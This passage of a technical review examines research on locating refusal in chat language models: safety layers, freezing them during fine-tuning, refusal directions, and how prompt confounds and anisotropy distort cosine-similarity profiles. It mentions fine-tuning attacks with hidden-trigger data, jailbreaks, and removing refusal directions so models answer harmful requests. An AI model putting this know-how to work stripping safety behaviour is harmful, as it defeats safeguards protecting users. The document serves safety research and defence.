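$$j^*=\arg\max_{j} R_\alpha(i,j)\quad\text{for }\alpha>1$$

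When α is below 1, as with Phi-3 (α = 0.8), they look for the minimum instead. They adjust the first layer with a similar search.

The peak marks a boundary only if scaling another safety layer raises the number of refusals and scaling an unrelated layer lowers it. The assumed reason for the drop is that the unrelated layer "dilutes" the influence of the others. This has some basis in how these models work, because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a larger contribution from one layer leaves a smaller share for the rest. But scaling an unrelated layer might also raise the number of refusals by disturbing prompts that were near the border, and the count alone can't distinguish this from the effect of scaling a safety layer.

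Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper list the final ranges:

| Model | Safety layers | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 to 12 | 32 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 to 14 | 32 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 6 to 11 | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11 to 15 | 32 |

These are only loosely "middle" layers. In the Llama models, the ranges start about a fifth of the way up and end before the halfway point, while Gemma's range extends past it. Shen Li's team proposed, based on these results and a map of attention scores, that a chat model works in three phases: an initial pass over the sentence, detection of malicious intent, and then semantic analysis and understanding. This order is odd because a model presumably needs to understand a fair amount of a request before it can recognize malicious intent.

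The term "safety layers" had already been used for different layers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had looked for such layers by pruning, or removing parts of the model and observing the effect. Shen Li's team report that those ranges differ entirely from their own. Pruning identifies layers that the model cannot do without, whereas their scaling method identifies layers that make the model refuse more when amplified. Still, a developer who wants to know which layers to protect would get incompatible answers from the two methods.

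### Freezing the layers

As a practical test, Shen Li's team froze the safety layers during fine-tuning, setting their updates to zero, and trained all the others. They call this method Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning. They tried it with ordinary data and three kinds of attack data: data with an implicit attack, data that plants a hidden trigger, and openly harmful examples. In Baek's account, models with frozen safety layers gave harmful answers much less often than models with every layer fine-tuned, and did about as well on the new task. Freezing also saves computation because there are fewer weights to update.

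This is the paper's most useful result, and it doesn't require the boundaries to be exact. If the weights that matter for refusal are mostly in layers 6 to 12, freezing layers 5 to 14 would probably protect them too. For the same reason, the result is only a rough test of where those weights are. Freezing any block of layers leaves less of the model free to change, so the result supports a particular location only to the extent that freezing other blocks of the same size protects refusal less.

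Results from other methods of choosing what to freeze are mixed. Zongmin Li and colleagues, who repeated the procedure in 2026, point to a method that freezes neurons and also preserved refusal. They contrast it with 2024 work by Boyi Wei and colleagues, who found that freezing selected individual weights did not protect the model from fine-tuning attacks. What each method freezes may explain part of the difference. Boyi Wei's team select a percentage of the weights in each weight matrix, so training can still change the other weights in every layer, whereas a fully frozen layer cannot change. Baek adds that the original study is limited because it covers few models, uses a small private collection of over-rejection prompts, and includes no tests against strong and varied jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training).

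### What a safety region would have to be

Before testing the safety layers and three other methods, Zongmin Li's team asked what a "safety region" would have to be. They propose three criteria:

- *Reliability.* Changing or freezing the region should change how safely the model behaves.
- *Locality.* Changing the region should leave the model's other abilities alone.
- *Convergent identifiability.* Different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same region, ideally an identical one.

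The safety layers do reasonably well on reliability, given the fall from 29 harmful answers to 9 and the freezing results. Locality is less clear, because freezing these layers leaves performance on the new task about the same, but amplifying them makes the model refuse harmless questions, an effect the scaling stage depends on. Zongmin Li's team observe that earlier work had mostly checked the first two criteria to some extent, but that nobody had checked convergence.

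Full convergence is a demanding standard, so the overlap between regions should also be compared with chance. One of the other three methods scores each weight by how much it affects the model's loss on refusals, then keeps the top 1%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the regions from ten prompt collections had 29% of their combined weights in common. The team call overlaps of this size low to moderate, which is accurate relative to the ideal of 100%. But ten random selections of 1% would have practically no weights in common, so the method is clearly finding something that persists from one prompt collection to the next. Part of the overlap isn't specific to safety. When the team removed the weights that ranked in the top 2% for ordinary requests, it dropped to 18%.

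The source of the prompts matters a lot. Nine of the ten collections were samples from the same large dataset, and the tenth was the set the original researchers used. For the neuron-based method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team removed the neurons that ordinary requests also rely on, then measured the overlap as they added the collections one at a time. Adding one of the nine samples last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which looks like convergence, but adding the original set last reduced it by 23.7%.

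### Repeating the cosine stage

To replicate the safety-layer results, Zongmin Li's team used the same four chat models and reused the original code where it was available. In the cosine stage, they kept the 100 harmless prompts and replaced the 100 harmful ones with each of nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public dataset of harmful questions. Every sample gave a profile with the same three phases, at nearly the same layers as in the original study. The team concluded that the evidence that safety layers exist does not depend on the choice of harmful prompts.

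That is a success for the method, but nine of the ten harmful sets come from one dataset, so they vary less than ten independent sets would. All ten comparisons also used the same 100 harmless prompts. If those prompts differ from the harmful ones in length, phrasing or subject as well as in harm, that difference could affect all ten profiles. Replacing the harmless prompts too, or pairing each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, would test this.

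### Repeating the scaling stage

The scaling stage was harder to repeat because the code for counting refusals was not available. Shen Li's team had explained that each model opens its refusals with a few fixed phrases, so Zongmin Li's team searched for those phrases and others they found themselves. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to classify each answer as a refusal, compliance or unclear, based on the question and the start of the answer.

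To check both methods, one of the researchers labeled 100 answers from each model by hand. They measured each method's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Phrase matching scored between 0.70 and 0.93, depending on the model, and GPT-4 scored between 0.88 and 0.98. Both are good enough to detect large changes in refusal. The rest of the replication uses GPT-4.

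With the original over-rejection prompts, the counts did not match the published ones:

- For Llama 2, neither method reproduced the number of refusals from the *unmodified* model.
- For Llama 3, the numbers of refusals during the search for the last safety layer had a different magnitude.
- For Phi-3, the minimum that should mark the last safety layer seemed to fall at the very end of the model, far above the published layer 15.

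The Llama 2 failure has no direct bearing on safety layers, because it appeared before anyone had scaled anything. The discrepancy must come from other differences, such as the chat template, the sampling method, the rule for counting a refusal, or the prompts themselves. Zongmin Li's team count 731 prompts in the set, ten more than the original study. The discrepancy does show that published refusal counts are hard to compare between laboratories, even for the same model.

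The next experiment is more informative because it changes only the prompts. The team drew two new sets from OR-Bench, a public collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Each set was as large as the original and was divided equally among ten categories. Starting from the published first layer, the team extended the range upward one layer at a time and counted refusals on all three sets.

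| Model | Published last safety layer | Results across the three prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | Peaks at layers 13, 16 and 28 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14 | Peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, with several peaks on each new set |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 11 | A smooth curve on the original set, with no precise end |
| Phi-3-mini | 15 | No minimum on either new set |

In Llama 3, a peak at layer 13 is one layer away from the published value, and on that evidence alone the replication would count as a success. But with a peak at layer 28, a range starting at layer 6 contains 23 layers, most of the model, instead of 7. The two ranges then share only 30% of their combined layers.

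Llama 2's results are a more serious problem for the search, which assumes that refusals rise as the range takes in safety layers and fall once it has passed them. That would give one peak, but Llama 2's curve has several. Either the safety layers are not contiguous, or scaling unrelated layers can also increase refusals.

### A stable profile with an unstable boundary

The replication reproduced the finding that these chat models' activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and that the difference at the last token grows over a similar range of layers whichever harmful prompts a researcher uses. But the claim that refusal comes from the weights of those layers relied on the scaling stage for its precision, and that stage gives different results for different prompts.

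The profile alone cannot show which layers produce refusal, because several mechanisms would produce the same curve. The layers where the gap widens may detect harmful content, copy the result of earlier detection to the last token, or prepare information that much later layers turn into a refusal. Repeating the measurement with a hundred more prompt sets would make the curve more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

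The unstable boundary doesn't show that refusal has no location, either. When neighboring ranges give similar counts, as in Gemma's smooth curve, a handful of prompts can move the peak by several layers, so the method could miss a real boundary. Zongmin Li's team offer several other explanations: the circuitry for safety may be spread out and may vary with the input, a safety region may exist without a precise edge, or other parts of the model may take over when a researcher freezes one part. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* provides some support for the idea of a spread-out mechanism. In its experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing a refusal direction from every layer except layer 12 worked as well as removing one from all 32.

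Zongmin Li's team acknowledge that their replication used mostly English prompts, a few models of moderate size and only four methods, and that their measure of overlap is narrow. They tested the upper end of the safety layers but took the lower end from the original paper. They describe their results as a diagnosis of how consistent these methods are, and do not dispute that the methods can be effective in particular settings. Their results do not refute the freezing result, since they did not repeat that experiment for the safety layers. A developer could reasonably freeze a wide block of layers around the published range and check whether the fine-tuned model still refuses. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that layer 12 belongs to the mechanism and layer 13 does not.

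### Choosing the least similar layers

*COSMIC* also starts from cosine similarity. Shen Li's team look for the layers where harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge, while *COSMIC* uses the 10% of layers where the two sets of prompts are least similar, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. The paper suggests that these layers are "likely downstream" of where the model forms refusal, which would make them a good place to observe refusal after the model has computed it.

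The method then uses those layers as a measuring station. It computes a difference-in-means direction for every layer at each of the last five token positions, which gives 160 candidates in a 32-layer model. For each candidate it runs two interventions. It adds the direction to the activations for harmless prompts and checks whether the result resembles the activations for harmful prompts, and it removes the direction from the activations for harmful prompts and checks whether the result resembles those for harmless ones. With $\bar a$ for the average harmless activation in the selected layers, $\bar b$ for the average harmful one, and plus and minus signs for adding and removing the direction, the score is

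$$\cos(\bar a_{+},\bar b)+\cos(\bar a,\bar b_{-})$$

The method selects the candidate with the highest score, after excluding the last fifth of the layers and any direction that changes the model's answers to harmless prompts too much. Computing the score doesn't require checking whether the model refuses, so it can be used on models whose refusals have no standard wording.

The directions that *COSMIC* chose often come from layers where harmful and harmless prompts are extremely similar by cosine. This can happen because a large component shared by both averages raises their cosine similarity but cancels out of the difference-in-means direction. In the invented early layer, the harmless and harmful averages were (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1). Adding 20 to the first coordinate of both raises their cosine from 0.6 to 0.996, but subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one still gives (0,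 0, 2). A researcher who searched only the least similar layers for a steering direction would have missed many of the ones that *COSMIC* chose.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen direction comes from layer 11 or layer 12, depending on how the researchers apply it. Both are at the upper end of the range that Shen Li's team found for the same model, which mildly supports the idea that something relevant to refusal is in place by then. The least similar layers usually come later in the network. For models with weak safety training, *COSMIC* restricts the search for low-similarity layers to the second half of the network, to match the pattern in well-aligned models. One similarity profile can therefore yield both an early "safety" region, where the gap opens, and a late one, where similarity is lowest.

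*COSMIC* also failed on Gemma-2-27B-IT, where harmful and harmless prompts have abnormally high cosine similarity throughout the model. With the simpler of its two ways of applying a direction, it selected one from layer 0. Removing that direction from the activations produced no harmful answers, and adding it produced almost no refusals. The direction that scores best in a comparison of cosine similarities can therefore have almost no effect on whether the model refuses.

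Another experiment bears on whether low similarity reflects refusal at all. The researchers gave six models a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) telling them to refuse every request in the same words. When only the prompts used to score the candidates included this instruction, *COSMIC* in 10 of 12 cases picked the same layer and token position as it had without the instruction. The researchers conclude that refusal remains visible in the activations even when every output is a refusal. But the models are then refusing both sets of prompts, which still differ in whether the requests are harmful, so the selected layers may reflect harmfulness rather than refusal.

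The results were less stable when the instruction was also added to the prompts used to compute the directions. In Qwen2.5-72B, the share of harmful prompts the model answered after the new direction was removed was 72 percentage points lower than with the earlier direction, so the new direction controlled refusal much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 22 points higher. A direction computed while the model refuses everything can apparently capture what controls refusal in one model but not in another.

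*COSMIC* describes the 10% rule as a useful heuristic that may not carry over to all models. The paper also says it did not investigate which layers directly cause refusal in a model's output.

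## What the prompt sets differ in besides harm

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets, which different people wrote for different purposes. The two sets therefore differ in topic, phrasing, length and punctuation as well as harm, and a similarity profile combines these differences in a single curve.

A simplified model of an activation makes the problem precise. Suppose each property $k$ of a prompt, such as being harmful or being about computers, adds its own vector to the activation:

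$$h_\ell(x) = c_\ell + \sum_k z_k(x)\,d_{\ell,k}$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the part that all prompts share, $z_k(x)$ is how strongly prompt $x$ has property $k$, and $d_{\ell,k}$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ uses for that property. The difference-in-means direction is then

$$r_\ell = \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{\,H} - \bar z_k^{\,B}\right) d_{\ell,k}$$

where the bars are averages over the harmful set $H$ and the harmless set $B$. Harm is one term in this sum. Every other property whose average differs between the sets adds a term too, and the profile can change at a layer because any of these vectors grew longer. Real activations are not this neatly additive, but the only general remedies are the ones the formula suggests: match the two sets on a property, or measure its contribution separately.

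### A cosine gap without any safety computation

Suppose a model represents only topic. Each activation has a shared coordinate that always equals 2, and one coordinate each for cooking, travel and computers. The coordinate for a prompt's topic is 0 in the first layer, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, and the other two topic coordinates are always 0. The harmless set has two cooking questions and two travel questions. The harmful set is narrower, with two prompts that both ask about breaking into computers.

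| Layer | Average angle, two harmless prompts | Average angle, one harmless and one harmful | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Second | 25° | 37° | 12° |
| Third | 40° | 60° | 20° |

The gap appears and widens as it does in the published profiles, although no coordinate depends on harm. It arises because two harmless prompts sometimes share a topic, while a harmless and a harmful prompt never do. Replacing the harmful prompts with "How do I reset my password?" and "How do I back up my phone?" gives exactly the same numbers.

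The variety of the harmless set matters as much as its topics. The gap in the third layer would be 60° if all four harmless prompts were about cooking, but 0° if each had its own topic, because two harmless prompts would then be as far apart as a harmless and a harmful one. The harmful prompts are the same in all three cases. Averaging each set before taking the cosine does not solve the problem, because the two averages still have a cosine of only 0.63 when the harmless prompts have four separate topics.

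A researcher can check for this by splitting a harmless set by topic, such as cooking and computers, and plotting the same profile. If a gap of similar size appears at the same layers, the harmful–harmless profile is not evidence that those layers are safety layers.

### Wording, form and the last character

Word counts alone are enough to tell many of the usual prompt sets apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer activations to separate common harmful sets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, from common harmless ones, such as Alpaca and Dolly. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases, and nothing from the model, mostly exceeded 95% on the same data.

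They then rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly labeled 99.5% of the original test prompts but only 20.6% of the rewritten ones, calling the rest malicious. When a language model rephrased these harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to 96%. The classifiers also labeled 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary as malicious.

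This is strong evidence that the classifiers relied on phrasing, but the model may still represent harm. When harm and phrasing coincide in the training data, a classifier can fit the data using either one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording independently and found that a harm classifier scored harmful prompts at 0.98 with either wording, against 0.23 for harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so the information about harm was present. An overall cosine between the two prompt sets is less able than either classifier to isolate harm, because it cannot be trained to ignore phrasing.

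A harm direction can mostly reflect a difference as small as whether prompts end in a period. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs and computed a harm direction for each at the last token of the request. Of their harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in prompts' positions along the harm direction. In the other four it accounted for only 3% to 5%, although each of the four had counterparts, trained on the same data with a different random seed, in which the last token dominated. Two researchers using the same prompts on nominally identical models could therefore measure different things.

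The token position explains part of this. The last token of the request differs from prompt to prompt, but the last token of the whole prompt is always the same. Chang and colleagues took the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, and for that direction the request's last token accounted for 19% to 57% of the variation, which is less but not negligible.

To correct for this, the team grouped the prompts by last token and subtracted the group's average from both a prompt's value along the direction and the rate at which the model failed to refuse it. Between two models trained on the same data, the one with the higher value for a prompt along its refusal direction tended to refuse that prompt more often. The strength of this relationship was 0.575 before the correction and 0.580 after it, or 0.506 when the team corrected only the values along the direction. The harm direction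 showed almost no such relationship, and the team stopped using it as a comparison.

A prompt's grammatical form can be detectable many layers before refusal can be predicted accurately. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) wrote each of 108 messages in three forms: a statement, a question, and a question followed by an affirmation. In Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers, a simple classifier identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer from layer 1 onward. A difference-in-means direction between refused and answered prompts first passed an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting refusal on held-out prompts at layer 31, and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

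Separation between statements and questions gave no reason to prefer layer 50 to layer 1. Xu and colleagues also conclude that separation alone cannot explain refusal. Their patching results fit the later layers better, because replacing activations had little effect on the first word of the answer up to layer 24, and the effect leveled off from about layer 51. However, from layer 46 on, the direction from statement to question had a cosine of about −0.6 with the refusal direction, so comparing statements with questions in those layers would mix form with refusal.

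### Matched prompts

The most direct way to remove such differences is to write the prompts in pairs. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* does this for refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of questions whose answers nobody could know. Each of its 213 sets has one prompt of each kind, plus a control for each that the model should answer. In one set, the unsafe prompt asks for a named neighbor's phone number, and its control asks for the number of the building's management office. The unknowable prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, and its control asks for the Library of Congress's number.

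Each control had to keep the original prompt's opening and key terms and share at least half of the two prompts' combined words. The researchers began with 600 candidate pairs and kept only sets in which all six test models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three were standard chat models, and the other three were versions the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

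In the paper's first test of the matching, the two controls in a set were more alike than the two refusal prompts at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the average cosine was 0.938 for the controls and 0.898 for the refusal prompts. The controls should be at least as similar if shared wording explains why the two refusal prompts resemble each other, so this result does not support the researchers' conclusion that it doesn't.

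Subtracting each control's activation from that of its refusal prompt gives better evidence because it cancels whatever the two have in common, including most of the topic and wording. The researchers averaged these differences for each kind of refusal. The cosine similarity between the two averages peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. In a separate collection of 125 matched sets, built from a public test of over-refusal, the peak for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76, close to the 0.78 for the original sets.

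Asking for a fictional character's phone number harms nobody, so the part that the two differences share is unlikely to be recognition of harm. It is a better candidate for refusal itself than anything found by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. But matched prompts can still differ in other ways. In the phone-number example, both refusal prompts name a person and both controls name an institution, and subtraction does not remove that difference. The paper notes that matched prompts can also differ slightly in their number of tokens and relies on subtraction to reduce the effect, but subtraction would not remove a consistent difference in length between refusal prompts and controls.

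The two kinds of refusal also overlap only in part. A classifier trained to tell unsafe requests from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on unknowable requests. One trained on unknowable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe requests, not far above chance.

Prompt sets can also share a topic but differ in the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 32 prompts that had been used to build a refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT, keeping each prompt's topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. The researchers rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, steered the model with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted how many refusals gave the new reason. They conclude that these directions mainly track the reason for refusing, which they could separate from the topic. However, turning safety prompts into requests that were too vague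 to answer, or that called for a different medium, had no measurable effect.

### Harmfulness and refusal

If the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, even perfectly matched pairs cannot show whether a difference reflects harm or refusal. Separating the two requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues computed the center of the harmful prompts that the model refused and the center of the harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which center the exceptions were closer to. They found that activations group by harm at the end of the request and by the coming response at the end of the whole prompt. Among the neighboring token positions they examined, activations grouped by harm only at the last token of the request.

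The grouping at the end of the request could come from the wording of the prompts. Harmful prompts from one dataset may end in similar ways, whether or not the model answers them, and Chang's team found that such endings can dominate the representation at this position. The steering experiment is harder to explain this way. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model say that a harmless request could cause harm, which a vector for sentence endings would be unlikely to do.

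The refusal part of that experiment has a weakness. Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No", and it kept answering "No" for harmless requests when they added the refusal direction. A reader of their online summary objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely, and that it is an open question whether models also have a deeper concept of declining. They also report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A harmful set dominated by one category could therefore give a different harmfulness profile from a mixed set, even if the model refuses both in the same way.

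The separation between the two directions varies by model and layer. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. *HARC* found a peak around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B but none in Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Yet when the same paper compares five model families at the end of the request and the end of the prompt, the two directions overlap most in Qwen and Mistral, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5-7B's low cosines.

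*HARC* computes the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations, changing only the token position. Any difference in topic or style between the datasets can therefore enter both directions and raise the cosine between them. The peak in cosine at layer 12 could mean that the model's representations of harmfulness and refusal converge there, or that both directions contain a large topic component at that depth.

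Confounds can also lower the cosine. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes an earlier version of its analysis in which a cosine of about 0.1 seemed to show that refusal was separate from harm. The prompts included many harmless questions that the model had refused because of alarming words, so the refusal direction partly captured those words. The researchers withdrew the interpretation after varying harm and wording independently. Zhao's steering result, unlike a low cosine alone, is still good evidence that the two directions do different things.

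### Stable results across prompt sets

Some changes of prompts have little effect on the result. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well a modified model preserves the refusal-related activations of the original. To test how much the score depends on prompts, they built five separate sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with only 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, and computed a difference-in-means direction from each set. Over layers 22 to 30, the ten pairs of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.939 and a minimum of 0.888.

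The layer profiles were also similar across all five sets. In each, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction grew through the network and stayed large in the middle-to-late layers. A direction from one set worked nearly as well on the others, with an average alignment of 0.287 compared with 0.298 on its own prompts. These results are surprisingly consistent for so few prompts, and they are evidence against the idea that such profiles merely reflect a researcher's choice of prompts.

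Stability across the five prompt sets is limited evidence that the profiles measure refusal, because a confound present in all five would reproduce as reliably as harm does. Huang and colleagues wrote the harmful prompts in their main set with sentence structures similar to the harmless ones, which should reduce differences in form and may partly explain the stability. They compared the sets on only one model and chose the layers by inspecting the curves. They also state that they do not assume the direction separates refusal from recognition of harm.

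The paper's main comparison uses the score on different models given the same prompts, which avoids much of the problem. Topic and wording stay constant, so a drop in the score must come from the model. Across 18 modified models, the score correlated at 0.93 with how rarely the models gave harmful answers. Individual models can still fall far from this trend. Two Llama variants aligned almost equally with the reference direction on harmful prompts (0.064 and 0.074), but one answered 94% of harmful requests and the other 28%.

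### Choosing a control

No single control covers all of these confounds:

| Control | Confound it addresses | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Topic, wording, length and form | Whatever the edit itself changes every time; harm and refusal still coincide |
| Shuffled labels | Separation by chance in a small sample | Every real difference between the sets |
| Harmless split by topic | A gap that any two topics would produce | Differences in form, and topics outside the split |
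| Sorting by the model's response | Harm standing in for refusal | Whatever made the model refuse some prompts and answer others |
| Pretrained version of the model | A gap that the text produces before chat training | Other effects of chat training |

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control to overrate because it doesn't separate harm from topic. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts, a classifier may find a boundary between two arbitrary groups, and retraining it on randomly assigned labels shows how well it does by chance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, a classifier separating refusal prompts from controls beat this baseline by about 0.45 in AUROC, while one separating the two kinds of refusal beat it by only 0.11. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to topic as well as their link to harm, so if all harmful prompts were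 about computers, a classifier that detected only that topic would easily beat the shuffled baseline. The 0.45 is informative because the prompts were already matched.

Sorting prompts by response works best when harmful and harmless prompts are analyzed separately. Comparing refused with answered prompts within either group holds harm roughly constant. The refused prompts may still be more explicit or contain more alarming words, so the researcher needs to match those properties too. Well-trained models rarely answer harmful prompts or refuse harmless ones when the requests are plain, which keeps the samples small.

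Shen Li's team found no gap in the pretrained control, which rules out an effect of the text alone. Differences in topic or form could still produce a gap after chat training. At the last token, a chat model is about to begin an answer, and requests for a recipe, code and a poem call for different openings. Chat training may therefore push ordinary requests apart as well. In the invented three-layer model, the topic coordinates could be 0 in every layer before chat training and 0, 1 and 2 after it. There would then be no gap before training and a 20° gap after it, even if the model had learned nothing about harm.

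A researcher could measure how much chat training widens the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and how much it widens the gap between two harmless topics at the same layers. Only the extra growth in the first gap would point to something specific to harm or refusal.

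## How anisotropy and outlier dimensions distort cosine similarity

Even with perfectly matched prompts, the cosine gap can widen or narrow from layer to layer while the harm signal stays the same. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two activations as seen from the origin. A language model's activations usually lie far from the origin and on the same side of it, so even unrelated prompts have a high cosine similarity. This tendency, called anisotropy, varies in strength with depth, and the similarity profile changes with it.

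### How a shared vector shrinks the difference

Take the additive model of an activation from the previous section, keep harm as the only property, and treat everything else that varies between prompts as noise:

$$h = c + y\,d + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the vector that all prompts share, $d$ is the harm vector, $y$ is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that differs from prompt to prompt. Write $M$, $S$ and $N$ for the squared lengths of $c$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$. Independent random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost at right angles, so the noise adds almost nothing to the dot product of two prompts. Assume that $c$ and $d$ are at right angles too. The dot product is then about $M+S$ for two prompts from the same set and $M-S$ for one from each set, and every activation has a squared length of about $M+S+N$. The average cosines are

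$$\cos_{\text{same}} \approx \frac{M+S}{M+S+N}, \qquad \cos_{\text{mixed}} \approx \frac{M-S}{M+S+N}$$

and the difference between them is

$$\frac{2S}{M+S+N}$$

With $S=4$, $N=20$ and no shared vector, the two cosines are 0.167 and −0.167, a difference of 0.333. With $M=400$, they are 0.953 and 0.934, a difference of 0.019. The information about harm is the same in both cases. Whatever $M$ is, the average Euclidean distance is about 6.3 between two harmless prompts and 7.5 between a harmless and a harmful one, and a linear classifier would separate the two sets equally well. Averaging each set before taking the cosine doesn't help, because the two averages still have a cosine of 0.98.

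The cosine gap, which is an angle, shrinks less, from 19° to 3.3°, because a small change in a cosine near 1 corresponds to a relatively large change in angle. When $M$ is large, the difference in cosines is roughly proportional to $1/M$ and the difference in angles to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Two researchers with the same activations could therefore publish differently shaped profiles because one plots cosines and the other plots angles.

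The shared vector grows a great deal with depth, so $M$ can change the shape of the profile, whereas an $M$ that was the same in every layer would only flatten it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed the average activation for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in ordinary web text, then averaged the results. In Gemma-2-2B, the length of this overall average rises from 25 to 424. The individual tokens' distance from it also grows, but at a different rate, and the ratio between the length and the distance determines the cosine. The last column below shows the hypothetical difference in cosines if harm made up one sixth of the squared spread in every layer, as it does with $S=4$ and $N=20$.

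| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Length of the shared vector | Average distance from it | Cosine of unrelated tokens, estimated | Difference in cosines with a constant share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The difference falls by two thirds and then rises by about a quarter between layers 14 and 20, although the share of harm never changes. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that something relevant to safety happens around layer 20. In GPT-2, the result of the same calculation stays fairly flat for most of the network, then drops to about a quarter of its earlier level over the last three layers. These figures are averages for single tokens, and the last token of a chat prompt may behave differently.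 *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word representations, found that average cosine similarity jumps at the second layer of every Llama model tested and then falls.

Anisotropy does much less harm to comparisons within a single layer. A shared vector pushes all the cosines in a layer toward 1 but largely preserves their order. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, tested this with a speech model whose activations are strongly anisotropic. Using recordings of 30 Spanish words, they searched 1,000 spoken sentences for each word by cosine similarity. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences, 55% contained the word, compared with 17% for a standard acoustic baseline. Cosine similarity can therefore be useful for ranking prompts at layer 20 even when every value is above 0.9. Anisotropy distorts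 a similarity profile more because the profile compares values from different layers.

### Outlier dimensions

The shared vector is often concentrated in a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, established this for four early transformers by splitting cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

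"All Bark and No Bite" measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity, and in layer 11 of GPT-2, three supplied about 81%. If anisotropy were a property of the whole space, each coordinate would contribute a similar amount. The paper calls these dominant coordinates rogue dimensions, and other papers call them outlier dimensions. The one in XLNet's final layer had an average value of 180, while that layer's other coordinates averaged close to zero.

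An outlier dimension can distort a profile in two ways. If its value is large but nearly constant, it adds to $M$ and shrinks every difference. If its value also varies a lot, it can determine which pairs look similar. To test for the second effect, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most, out of 768, and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained under 3% of the variation in XLNet's final layer and under 5% in layer 11 of BERT, so the removed coordinate had largely determined which pairs looked similar.

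The rogue dimensions responded strongly to periods and to a token's position in the text. This is a concern for refusal research because harmful and harmless prompts can differ in these ways. Chang's prompts, for example, differed in their final punctuation. An outlier dimension that responds to punctuation could turn that small difference into a large cosine gap at the last token of the request. Measuring at the last token of the whole prompt avoids the punctuation problem, but that token's position still depends on the prompt's length.

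Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the output. The mismatch was milder in BERT. A profile dominated by such coordinates would mostly describe a part of the activation that has little effect on the model's behavior.

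### Massive activations in newer models

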